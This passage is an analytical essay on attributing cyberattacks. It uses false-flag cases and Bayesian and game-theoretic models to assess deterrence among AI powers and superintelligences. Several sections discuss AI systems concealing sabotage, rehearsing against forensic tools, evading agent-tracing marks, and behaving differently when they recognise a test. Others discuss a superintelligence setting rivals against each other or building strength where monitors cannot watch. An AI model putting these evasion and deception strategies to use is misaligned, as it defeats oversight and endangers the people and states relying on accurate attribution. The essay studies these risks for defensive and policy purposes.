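Another clue seemed much harder to fake. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record into each program, listing the tools that produced it. In the part of the malware that wiped files, this record was identical to one in earlier malware from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. The Russian security company Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February but thought it was too good to be true. Its analysts found that the record didn't fit the rest of the file. According to the record, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, from the 1990s, but the file referred to a component that did not exist then, and its start-up code came from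 the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the record from the North Korean malware. Kaspersky also found a second sample, apparently built less than two hours after the attack, with a genuine record. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to replace it with the fake one.

Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, four weeks after the attack. By then the forgery had fooled several experts into blaming North Korea, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns*. Exposing the forgery did not identify the attacker, and Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* described the question of authorship as still open.

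American intelligence officials seem to have been quicker. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reports that in late February, about 16 days after the attack, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses. Official confirmation came in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) named a GRU unit as responsible, with a stated probability of at least 95 per cent, and said the unit had tried to disguise itself as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The same day, the United States announced charges against six of the unit's officers, who are unlikely to stand trial.

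According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), two of the six officers developed parts of both NotPetya and the Olympic malware. The resemblance to NotPetya was therefore probably at least partly a real clue. But Talos had suspected that the malware's author planted some of the similarities. Once investigators know that an attacker plants evidence, they start to doubt the genuine evidence too.

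### Turla's Iranian servers

Attackers can also leave real clues that point to someone else, instead of forging one as the Olympic attackers did. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency disclosed that Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, the FSB, had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers. Turla used their tools and servers to spy on targets in dozens of countries, mostly in the Middle East. A victim who traced such an intrusion could have found Iranian malware receiving instructions from an Iranian group's server. The victim would have had good reason to suspect Iran, and no forged record to reveal the deception.

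In November 2017 the British agency described two of the tools as Turla's own, and only later concluded that they were very likely Iranian. Turla helped expose the arrangement by scanning the internet for machines that the Iranian tools had already infected, which the tools' real owners would not have needed to do. The full disclosure came nearly two years after the first British warning, although the security company Symantec had reported in June 2019 that Turla had hijacked an Iranian group's servers. The two agencies thought the Iranians had not known that Turla was using their tools. Turla gained both access and a disguise, though it may have wanted the access more.

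### What imitation does to evidence

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much imitation weakens evidence. The investigator starts with the odds that A rather than B is guilty and multiplies them by each clue's likelihood ratio, which is how often the clue appears in A's attacks divided by how often it appears in B's. To use invented numbers, a trace that appears in 90 per cent of A's attacks and 1 per cent of B's has a likelihood ratio of 90. If A and B were equally likely to be guilty beforehand, finding the trace makes the odds 90 to 1 that A is guilty, a probability of about 99 per cent.

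If B learns to plant the trace, so that it appears in half of B's attacks, the ratio falls to 90/50, or 1.8, and the probability that A is guilty falls to 64 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold used in earlier examples. B could lower the probability to that threshold by planting the trace in only about three attacks out of ten.

The consequences depend on whether the victim knows about the planting. The table covers a case where A and B attack equally often, and the victim detects every attack and punishes anyone it considers more than 75% likely to be guilty.

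| | A's attacks for which A is punished | B's attacks for which B is punished | B's attacks for which A is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| B never plants the trace | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| B plants it, and the victim doesn't know | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| B plants it, and the victim knows | 0% | 50% | 0% |

While the victim doesn't know about the false flags, it punishes A for half of B's attacks. Once it finds out, it stops acting on the trace, so A can attack without being punished. B gains the same amount either way. Publicly exposing a false flag therefore protects the framed party but also gives it cover for its own attacks.

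More clues may not help, because a forger who copies one of A's habits will probably copy the others too. Three independent traces like the one above would have a combined ratio of 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000. But if all three appear together in half of B's attacks, the combined ratio is about 1.5. This is less than one trace was worth on its own, because A leaves all three only 73 per cent of the time. The file name, the wiping routine and the hidden record in the Olympic malware all pointed to North Korea, but together they deserved little more weight than any one of them, since a single author could have copied them all.

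The harder a clue is to fake, the more it can count as evidence. If B can plant a clue pointing to A in a share q of its attacks, the likelihood ratio favoring A as the attacker can't be higher than 1/q, however distinctive the clue looks. A victim with a threshold of 0.9 and no prior reason to suspect A more than B needs a ratio of 9, so it must be confident that B could fake the clue in fewer than one attack in nine. Code that anyone can download fails that test. A recording of the attacker's officers discussing the operation might pass, but Talos pointed out that agencies with such evidence may be the least willing to share it.

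A forger also has to notice everything that needs forging. The Olympic attackers copied the hidden record but left a file that contradicted it. Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*, a summary of a Wired article, reports that the analyst Michael Matonis traced the operation to the GRU by starting from the booby-trapped documents the attackers had sent out. Proving that evidence was forged does not fully clear the party it incriminates. North Korea could in principle have planted a clumsy copy of its own record to look framed. That seems far-fetched for the Olympics, but a victim facing a much cleverer opponent would have to allow for it.

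### Catalytic war

The planted clues implicated North Korea in an attack on South Korea at a ceremony where athletes from the two countries marched together. Russia was probably taking revenge for a doping ban that kept its athletes from competing under their own flag. There is no sign that it wanted a war, but another attacker might. Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) listed catalytic war among the ways a nuclear war could start. In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately provokes two others into fighting each other, for its own reasons.

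A third party that gains when two others fight could start a nuclear war between them by attacking one and making it look like the other's work. This would succeed only if the victim retaliated before finding out who was responsible. The idea remains theoretical because no nuclear war has ever started. Missiles made such a deception difficult because victims could trace them, but cyberattacks make it easier, as in Baliga's example of a staged Chinese hack.

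In the first section's example, an attacker with a prize worth 4 expected to lose 4.86 and held back. The victim identified the culprit behind 60 per cent of the attacks it detected. If it blames the attacker's main rival for the other 40 per cent, the rival is punished for about 32 per cent of all attacks, rather than 40, because the victim misses some attacks and leaves others unanswered. Attacking then becomes worthwhile if the attacker values the damage to its rival at more than about 2.7. The condition (h − f) × c > g fails because the gain g now includes the expected damage to the rival.

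Suppose an attacker would lose 10 if the victim retaliated against it, but values the damage from retaliation against its rival at more than 15. If the victim hits the true culprit in six cases out of ten and the rival in the other four, the attacker loses 6 on average from retaliation and gains more than 6. A victim that retaliates more readily therefore makes the attack more attractive. A heavier punishment would not fix this if it fell just as heavily on the rival. The victim would have to improve its attribution, or wait.

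Among AI powers, the one losing the race has the most obvious motive for such a provocation. A state with no hope of catching up would benefit if the two leaders wrecked each other's data centres. A superintelligence that wanted to be the only one left would likewise benefit from setting its rivals against each other.

### Stuxnet and the advantage of unreliable machines

A false flag still leaves the victim looking for somebody to punish. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, prompted no such search for years. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, found the worm in June 2010. Symantec later found an earlier version that had been in circulation by November 2007, so the worm may have gone unnoticed outside the operation for two and a half years or more.

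The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the Stuxnet worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Such damage could pass for ordinary breakdowns. The journalist Kim Zetter reports that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year because of defects, so the estimated loss was comparable to about a year of normal replacements.

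The public learned in stages who was probably responsible. During 2010, researchers worked out that the worm's target was probably Iran's enrichment programme. That narrowed the suspects to a few governments, and journalists soon pointed to the United States and Israel. In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, described a joint American and Israeli operation in detail. Neither government has formally acknowledged it. The best public evidence again came from people who knew about the operation, two years after the worm was discovered and more than four years after its early version.

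| Case | First explanation | What exposed the truth | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Olympics | North Korea, among others | A forged record that did not match its file; intelligence sources | Four weeks for the forgery, 32 months for official blame |
| Turla | Tools wrongly described as Turla's own; victims could have suspected Iran | Turla searching for other people's infections | Nearly two years from the first British warning |
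| Stuxnet | Faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage | Outside researchers, then unnamed officials | At least two and a half years to discovery, two more to a detailed account |

Large AI models may offer saboteurs even better cover than centrifuges. As an invented example, suppose that a rival sabotages one training run in twenty and always spoils it, and that a fifth of the other runs disappoint for ordinary reasons. When a run disappoints, the chance that sabotage was the cause is about 21 per cent, and no sensible government would retaliate on that basis. If only 1 per cent of the other runs disappointed, that chance would be about 84 per cent. A developer can therefore improve its chances of detecting sabotage by making its training more predictable.

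### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to build deterrence on this kind of vulnerability. Under its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A rival that built a superintelligence could overpower other states if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would let a rival proceed, and that MAIM already describes the situation because data centres are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

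"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks on a ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres or power plants to broader hostilities. It compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet. It notes that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which provides cover for sabotage, and that some attacks leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble.

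But Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads sabotage and escalates needlessly. That is hard to reconcile with disguising sabotage as a software fault, since the disguise is meant to make the victim misread it. Elsewhere they warn that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure may be hard to trace, which could tempt attackers and lead to severe conflict between great powers. The same worry applies to the attacks they recommend.

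### Does MAIM need attribution?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. One is that a country under nuclear attack knows who is attacking it. They think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on this point, because advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style, communications and operating habits, and an attack might come from a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator to punish.

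Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard and that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could prove who did it.

They are right about one of the two relationships involved. In MAIM the offence is a dangerous AI project and the penalty is sabotage, so the saboteur is the state that has to identify an offender. It usually knows which country's data centres it is looking at. Sabotage that makes a project fail is a form of denial, so it works even if the target doesn't know who was responsible.

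Attribution also matters after the sabotage, when the target, like any other victim, needs it to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that fear of escalation might deter the saboteur, since the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. This objection and their objection about attribution partly cancel out, because a saboteur that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear a nuclear response. Poor attribution therefore makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes it more likely that the target will retaliate against the wrong country, or that a third party will carry out the sabotage and let the main rival take the blame. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address either possibility.

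### Watching the rival instead of the saboteur

If sabotage is itself the punishment, then h is the chance that it hits a project that crosses the line, and f is the chance that it hits one that does not. Both depend on how well states can monitor each other's laboratories. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can do this well enough and gives an example of each error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing programme, which raises f. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing, which lowers h.

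Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress may come from better algorithms, as it did when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. Development is spread across many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. A state may also spread false information that understates its progress, and rivals may treat the spying itself as a provocation. The danger he describes resembles Schelling's threat without assurance. If each side fears that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

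Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They expect inspections and other verification to reduce it over time. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM compared with an uncontrolled race, but a weaker defence of the claim that MAIM works now, because states don't yet have the inspections.

Another critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. It sets out seven conditions for deterrence, including a red line that others can monitor and a penalty larger than the gain. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this comes very late and that states could approach it in small steps, none of which would justify an attack.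 MIRI also considers the argument circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, but the threat works only if states can already see what they are threatening.

Its main proposal is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also make blame easier to assign, although MIRI does not make this argument. A state can see a large data centre by satellite, so it would make fewer mistakes about who had crossed the line. A state that objects to the building itself can also say so openly, and does not need to hide its response among the ordinary faults of a training run.

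### Nothing to lose by trying

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. By the figure it cites, Stuxnet affected 11 per cent of vulnerable centrifuges. It argues that AI developers would notice most interference with training and could return to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small. Players may also take risks that governments would not.

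A related objection, made by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND and quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged, because the project is lost either way. Deterrence can therefore require sabotage to have a very high success rate. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. Only a success rate above 90 per cent would deter the state. If successful sabotage also brought a punishment of 20 against the state's other assets, the required rate would fall to 75 per cent. But such a punishment is much harder to carry out secretly, and it brings back the risk of a wider war.

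Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would go ahead whatever the consequences. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney is less confident. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent, the chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and multiplying them assumes that the three steps are largely independent.

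### Does a saboteur want to be recognised?

A saboteur that only wants to delay a rival does best when the rival suspects nothing, because an engineer who blames a faulty chip will not look for an intruder. But if the saboteur wants to deter the rival from trying again, the rival has to notice the sabotage, since a developer that blames a spoiled training run on bad luck gets no message. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other communication fails, early escalations can themselves "act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney likewise thinks that small attacks could show where China's limits lay before anything worse happened.

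| What the target concludes | Effect on the current project | Effect on its next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Delay | None, or it builds in more time for failures |
| Sabotage by somebody unknown | Delay, then better security | It may hold back, but it doesn't know whom to bargain with |
| Sabotage by a known rival | Delay, then better security | It can hold back, bargain or retaliate |

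Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that attribution does not matter is most plausible in the middle row. A state that believes some rival will always wreck a dangerous project can decide that the project is a waste of money without knowing which rival would do it. But the threat also has to include a promise not to attack if the state stops. An anonymous saboteur can't make that promise, and the state can't check whether the attacks on its ordinary AI services come from the same source or from a different enemy with different demands.

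The saboteur might therefore identify itself to the target in private while denying everything in public. It would have to prove its claim, since a weak state could take credit for an accidental failure. The most convincing proof would be details that only the saboteur knew, but those would also help the target repair the weakness. Delaney describes a case in which China merely claims to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even a false claim could benefit China, because the United States might then be unable to trust the model for military work.

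Stuxnet suggests that even a state that recognises an attack may not be deterred. After 2010 Iran knew about the worm and had good reason to suspect the United States and Israel, but it repaired the damage and installed thousands more centrifuges. Iran's leaders may have thought that giving up would not end the attacks, or that the programme was worth the losses. A state racing for superintelligence could easily reason the same way.

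## Would superintelligent investigators outdo superintelligent concealment?

Human analysts noticed that the forgers of the Olympic malware had forgotten to replace one record, and that Turla had given itself away by scanning for other people's infections. A superintelligent attacker would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a superintelligent investigator would need fewer to identify it. Neither system exists, so judging which improvement would matter more depends mostly on argument, though experiments with today's AI models test some of the premises.

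### The case for the investigators

A large attack takes many steps, and any of them may leave evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has 100 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving a trace that identifies the attacker. The chance of at least one such trace is about 87 per cent. Investigators can also keep evidence they don't yet understand, so the attacker has to defeat future forensic methods as well as current ones.

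The assumption of independence is weak, because an attacker that knows how to hide one step may know how to hide them all. If there is an even chance that the victim can't detect the attacker's methods at all, the 87 per cent falls to 43, and no number of extra steps raises it above 50. Even if the victim finds traces, they may not reveal who was behind the attack. Hugging Face recovered some 17,600 of its attacker's actions and still didn't know whose agent it was.

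Only a few parties could carry out an attack that requires superintelligence, so a victim needs weaker evidence to identify the attacker. With two equally likely suspects, the victim can be 75 per cent sure that the first did it if the evidence is three times as likely when the first is guilty as when the second is. With 1,000 equally likely suspects, the evidence has to be almost 3,000 times as likely to give the same confidence. A clue that a rival could plant in a quarter of its attacks might settle a case between two superintelligences, but it would be nearly worthless in a search among a thousand hackers.

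This argument works only if the list of suspects is complete. It also leaves out the possibility that one suspect will frame another. The few parties capable of such an attack are probably the ones best able to imitate each other, and an attacker with only one rival knows which party to frame.

AI also makes investigation cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they knew. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between one and four dollars. In a larger task, matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, language models raised the share of accounts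 correctly matched from 0.1 to 45.1 per cent, with 99 per cent of proposed matches correct.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the gain to lower cost, not superhuman insight, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals. Their subjects also weren't hiding, since they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers warn that the method would probably find fewer people who were trying to hide. Cheaper analysis helps a victim examine all the evidence it has, but doesn't give it access to a rival's machines, where the decisive evidence in the cyber cases usually was.

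Investigators can test an AI suspect repeatedly in ways they can't test a human one. A victim that captures an agent, or obtains a copy of the same model, can put the copy in the intruder's situation hundreds of times and watch what it does. This might show which model was responsible, and even whether it would have attacked without orders, which is very hard to establish from logs. But a copy that recognised the test could behave differently. A careful attacker would also send an agent that had no information about who sent it, and would guard its best model more closely than anything else.

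### The case for the attackers

People have argued for decades about whether cyber conflict favours attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, asked how AI would change each, and found no single answer. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in International Security, argues that AI strengthens defence more than offence. Neither conclusion settles whether attackers can be identified, because a defender can repel an intruder without learning who it was.

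Some of the attacker advantages that Lohn lists help an attacker stay anonymous. Attackers choose their targets, timing and goals, so a patient one could wait until its victim was already quarrelling with somebody else. But Lohn also lists advantages for defenders, who determine the digital terrain and can observe their own networks. The attacker therefore has to act on a network where the victim decides what to record and where to keep the records.

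An attacker that knows which forensic tools the victim uses can also rehearse, testing its plan against its own copy of them and revising it until the tools find nothing or the evidence points to a rival. A superintelligence could do this thousands of times before it acted. Keeping the tools secret would prevent such rehearsals, but attackers who don't know how good the victim's forensics are may not be deterred by them.

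A better answer is to publish the method and keep a random detail secret. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method for agents that rent their model from a company. An investigator places marks in material the agent will read, then asks the company to search its records for a session that contains them. The simplest mark is a distinctive code. The company can find it with an ordinary text search, but an operator can remove it by rewriting incoming text.

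The more durable marks are properties of the material, such as its topic and tone, that the agent needs to do its job. The investigator picks five at random from a longer list, and a session counts as a match if it has at least three or four of the five, depending on the kind of material.

| Material | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Operator rewrites everything | Operator knows the list and rewrites what is on it | Unmarked material that matches anyway |
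|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

An operator that knew the list could usually avoid a match in conversations, which are short and carry each property in only a few places. Chocron and colleagues also considered an operator that knew everything about the method except the random draw. This operator could avoid a match for certain only by refusing any material with too many of the listed properties. At the stricter settings they used for this test, it had to refuse 84 per cent of ordinary conversations and 46 per cent of ordinary web pages.

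The method is better for narrowing a search than for supporting an accusation. If 1,000 unrelated sessions were running and matched as often as the unmarked web pages did, it would flag about 106 innocent ones. It also doesn't apply to an operator that runs its own model, which probably includes a government with its own superintelligence, or to a company that colludes with the operator.

### When every attacker uses the same tools

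Investigators recognise attackers by their habits, and attackers who use the same AI model may have the same habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 play the part of five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In 20 runs of about six hours each, the agents attacked simulated networks while other AI agents defended them.

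On an office network, the attackers broke in every time. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques they used appeared in the published profile of the group they were playing, depending on the group. On a better-partitioned military network, the defences contained nearly every attack at the edge, and the attackers showed little sign of any particular identity. All five versions behaved alike in the opening stages on both networks.

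Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for a state's hackers, which would fundamentally undermine attribution by technique. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, similarly says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that sophisticated false flags used to require considerable expertise and that AI can help attackers imitate others.

The experiment supports a narrower claim. It mainly measured overlap with a published profile, not whether an investigator would have blamed the wrong group. Overlap is hard to interpret because many techniques appear in several groups' profiles. Unlike some of the real groups, the agents wrote no custom malware and did little to cover their tracks. Most of the authors work for the company that built the agent software. The uniform opening stages are better evidence, though they come from one model in one software framework.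 They suggest that shared tools make attackers anonymous more readily than they make one attacker look like another.

*ARCANE* (2026) describes an attempt to recognise the same attackers across campaigns. Its accuracy stayed between 20.6 and 25.2 per cent across five levels of evasion. The paper concludes that evasion isn't the main obstacle, because the attackers already resemble each other too closely. That may be right, but the method was wrong about three times in four, so evasion had little accuracy to reduce.

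Attackers who use the same tools, such as an AI model, may also share a supplier that can tell its customers apart, as Anthropic did in 2025, unless they run the model on their own machines.

Finally, an attack can destroy the hardware that recorded it, and even a superintelligent investigator cannot recover the record if nobody copied it. A victim can guard against this by keeping copies at several sites or with a third party. Missing records also suggest that somebody removed them, but this helps a victim detect an attack more than attribute it.

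### How accurate is AI attribution today?

*AURA* (2025) tested whether language models could use evidence about an intrusion to identify which of more than 150 known groups was behind it. GPT-4o's first guess was right 63 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat worse at naming the group, but its first guess at the country was right 83 per cent of the time, and the right country was always among its first two guesses.

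Identifying the country matters more for retaliation, and 83 per cent accuracy would exceed the threshold of 0.75 used in earlier examples. But the reported percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so the test may have included as few as 30 cases. With 25 right answers out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to more than nine-tenths. Reports about the same groups may also have been in the models' training data. Balassone and colleagues cite other work in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, a serious fault when a victim has to compare a probability with a threshold.

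Many attribution systems choose only among known culprits, so they always name one. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, built a system that can decline to name anyone. They trained two yes-or-no classifiers for each hacking group on malware that analysts had already attributed. The system runs the classifiers in order of reliability and names the group whose classifier first accepts the sample. If none accepts it, the system names nobody. On malware from 12 groups, this cut wrong attributions by 52 per cent compared with a system that always had to choose, and lost only 3 per cent of the correct ones.

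In the hardest test, 87 per cent of the samples came from 60 groups that the system had never seen. It did not attribute 94 per cent of those samples to any group. When it attributed a sample from a familiar group, it was right 95 per cent of the time.

Both figures are impressive, but neither measures how often an accusation is right, which is what a victim needs to know. Of 1,000 samples in that test, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the system would wrongly blame a familiar group for about 52 of them. Even if it named a group for all 130 remaining samples, it would be right about 124 times. At most 68 per cent of its accusations would be correct, which is below the threshold of 75 per cent. The system would do much better where unfamiliar attackers were rare.

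These results concern malware that nobody had designed to fool the system. *RoMA* (2025) describes a classifier trained on deliberately altered malware so that disguise and impersonation will mislead it less. It also reports that existing training methods for such classifiers leave much room for improvement. For ordinary source code, *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) found that language models show promise at recognising a programmer from a few samples of earlier work.

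*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested several ways of prompting a language model to write like a particular person, using material including tweets and emails from the energy company Enron. Programs that judge whether two texts have the same author rejected most of the imitations, and changing the prompt made little difference.

More determined imitators succeed more often. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that more strategic attacks, using openly available models, succeeded up to 78 per cent of the time at impersonating someone and up to 92 per cent at hiding the true author. Typical rates are lower. If the same difference held for cyberattacks, anonymity would be easier than a false flag, because an anonymous attacker only has to avoid looking like itself.

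None of these experiments measures what would happen between superintelligences. The models tested are far from superintelligent, and developers have already replaced several. Human analysts labelled the malware, so a classifier that scores 100 per cent has only learned to agree with those analysts, including where they are wrong, and the test could not show that it had surpassed them. In most of the tests only one side adapts, whereas a superintelligent attacker and its investigator would each adapt to the other's methods.

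### Cheaters who weigh the risk

Cryptography offers some guarantees that don't depend on which side is cleverer. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data to each other. Cryptographers had mostly assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the rules while trying to learn more than it should, or do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is embarrassing and damaging.

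Their guarantee uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating succeeds with probability p, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least ε × p. With g as the prize and c as the punishment, as in the first section, cheating brings an average gain of p × g and an average punishment of at least ε × p × c. Since both amounts are proportional to p, a cheater can't make cheating worthwhile by being more cautious. It gains only if g exceeds ε × c. With a prize of 4 and a punishment of 10, an ε above 0.4 deters it. In a stricter version of the guarantee, a cheater who is caught also loses the prize, and an ε of about 0.29 is enough.

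Aumann and Lindell achieve this with random checks. One party sends several encrypted versions of the computation, and the other randomly picks all but one to be opened. A sender who tampers with one of ten copies escapes detection only if that copy stays closed. With three copies and a similar precaution for the input data, ε is one half. With ten, it is about 0.9.

A cleverer cheater does no better unless it can predict the random choice or break the encryption, because it has to commit itself before the choice is made. The marks that Chocron and colleagues drew at random work on a similar principle.

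Real-world attacks lack two features of this setting. Aumann and Lindell could design the rules so that a cheater always ran a known risk of being caught, but nobody designed power grids or data centres that way. And when only two parties take part, the honest one knows who cheated without having to investigate.

A victim that identifies its attacker may still be unable to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that a party who catches a cheater also receives a certificate it can publish as proof, and no dishonest party can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that the fear of public exposure would make even a small chance of detection an effective deterrent. Such certificates would be very useful to states that can't check a superintelligence's reasoning but could check a certificate it presents. So far they exist only for computations run under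 the protocol.

### The attacker's dilemma

A 2026 argument in discussions of AI safety, based partly on this work, is that several powers could coexist without a ruler strong enough to punish them all. Such a ruler would be necessary if the "defender's dilemma" always held, meaning that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. According to the argument, there can also be an "attacker's dilemma", because an attacker has to stay hidden throughout an operation and is exposed if the defender notices it even once. Attacking then stops being worthwhile if attackers are likely enough to be caught, suffer enough when they are, or lose the prize before they can use it.

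According to this argument, deterrence is particularly effective when the chance of detection rises with the size and number of attacks. Bigger attacks usually offer more to gain, so the risk of detection grows with the temptation. They also tend to involve more people, any of whom may reveal the attack, as Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance. This may not apply to AI, because a superintelligence could staff a large operation with copies of itself, which might have no reason to inform on it.

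The claim about size is right up to a point. In the table, each step of an attack again carries a 2 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and adds 0.1 to the prize. The punishment is 10, the victim always retaliates, and innocent parties run no risk.

| Steps in the attack | Prize | Chance that the victim identifies the attacker | Expected punishment | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18% | 1.8 | holds |
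| 50 | 5 | 64% | 6.4 | holds |
| 100 | 10 | 87% | 8.7 | fails |
| 200 | 20 | 98% | 9.8 | fails |

The largest attacks are the easiest to trace and the hardest to deter. The chance of identification can't exceed 100 per cent, but the prize can keep growing. In this example, the prize overtakes the expected punishment at about 80 steps. A victim with good forensics could therefore deter theft and minor sabotage but still face an attack from a rival that hoped to win outright.

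Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, objects that superintelligence would undo three assumptions behind the argument: that the victim survives the attack, that somebody can punish the attacker, and that the contest takes place on a finite field that rivals can monitor. Herd expects a superintelligence to invent new weapons and build up its strength where rivals can't watch, perhaps underground or in space. The less it cared about anything except its own survival, the less it would fear retaliation that couldn't reach its backups. He allows that the attacker's dilemma might hold among less powerful AI systems, but doubts that the period when AI is that limited would last long.

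Herd is persuasive about survival and punishment, because better forensics can't provide either. His point about monitoring is more open to doubt, because moving equipment underground or into space to build a hidden industrial base takes energy, materials and transport that rivals could look for. But they would have to notice early and agree on what they were seeing.

### Equal rivals, stronger attackers and stronger victims

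Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether investigators or attackers are more skilled. We can model this with the attack that has 50 steps, a prize of 5 and a punishment of 10, by letting the chance that each step identifies the attacker depend on the two sides' relative skill.

| Who is ahead | Chance per step | Chance that the victim identifies the attacker | Expected punishment | Deterrence |
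|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 0.2% | 9.5% | 0.95 | fails |
| Neither | 2% | 64% | 6.4 | holds |
| The victim | 10% | 99.5% | 9.95 | holds |

The middle row is not reassuring, because its result depends on a 2 per cent chance per step, which does not follow from equal intelligence. At 1 per cent, the expected punishment would be 3.95 and deterrence would fail. Between equals, the outcome depends on how many steps the attack needs, whether its traces can all fail together, who holds the records, and whether the victim can make random checks. Claims that forensics or concealment will win simply because AI is becoming more capable leave out most of these factors.

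A stronger attacker could rehearse against a good model of the victim's forensics, and might leave traces that the victim couldn't recognise. The victim's main hope would then be stored evidence, which it might be able to interpret once its own systems catch up. Identifying the attacker late helps only if the victim can still retaliate, and in the model from *The Polarity Problem* a victim that lags too far behind doesn't survive.

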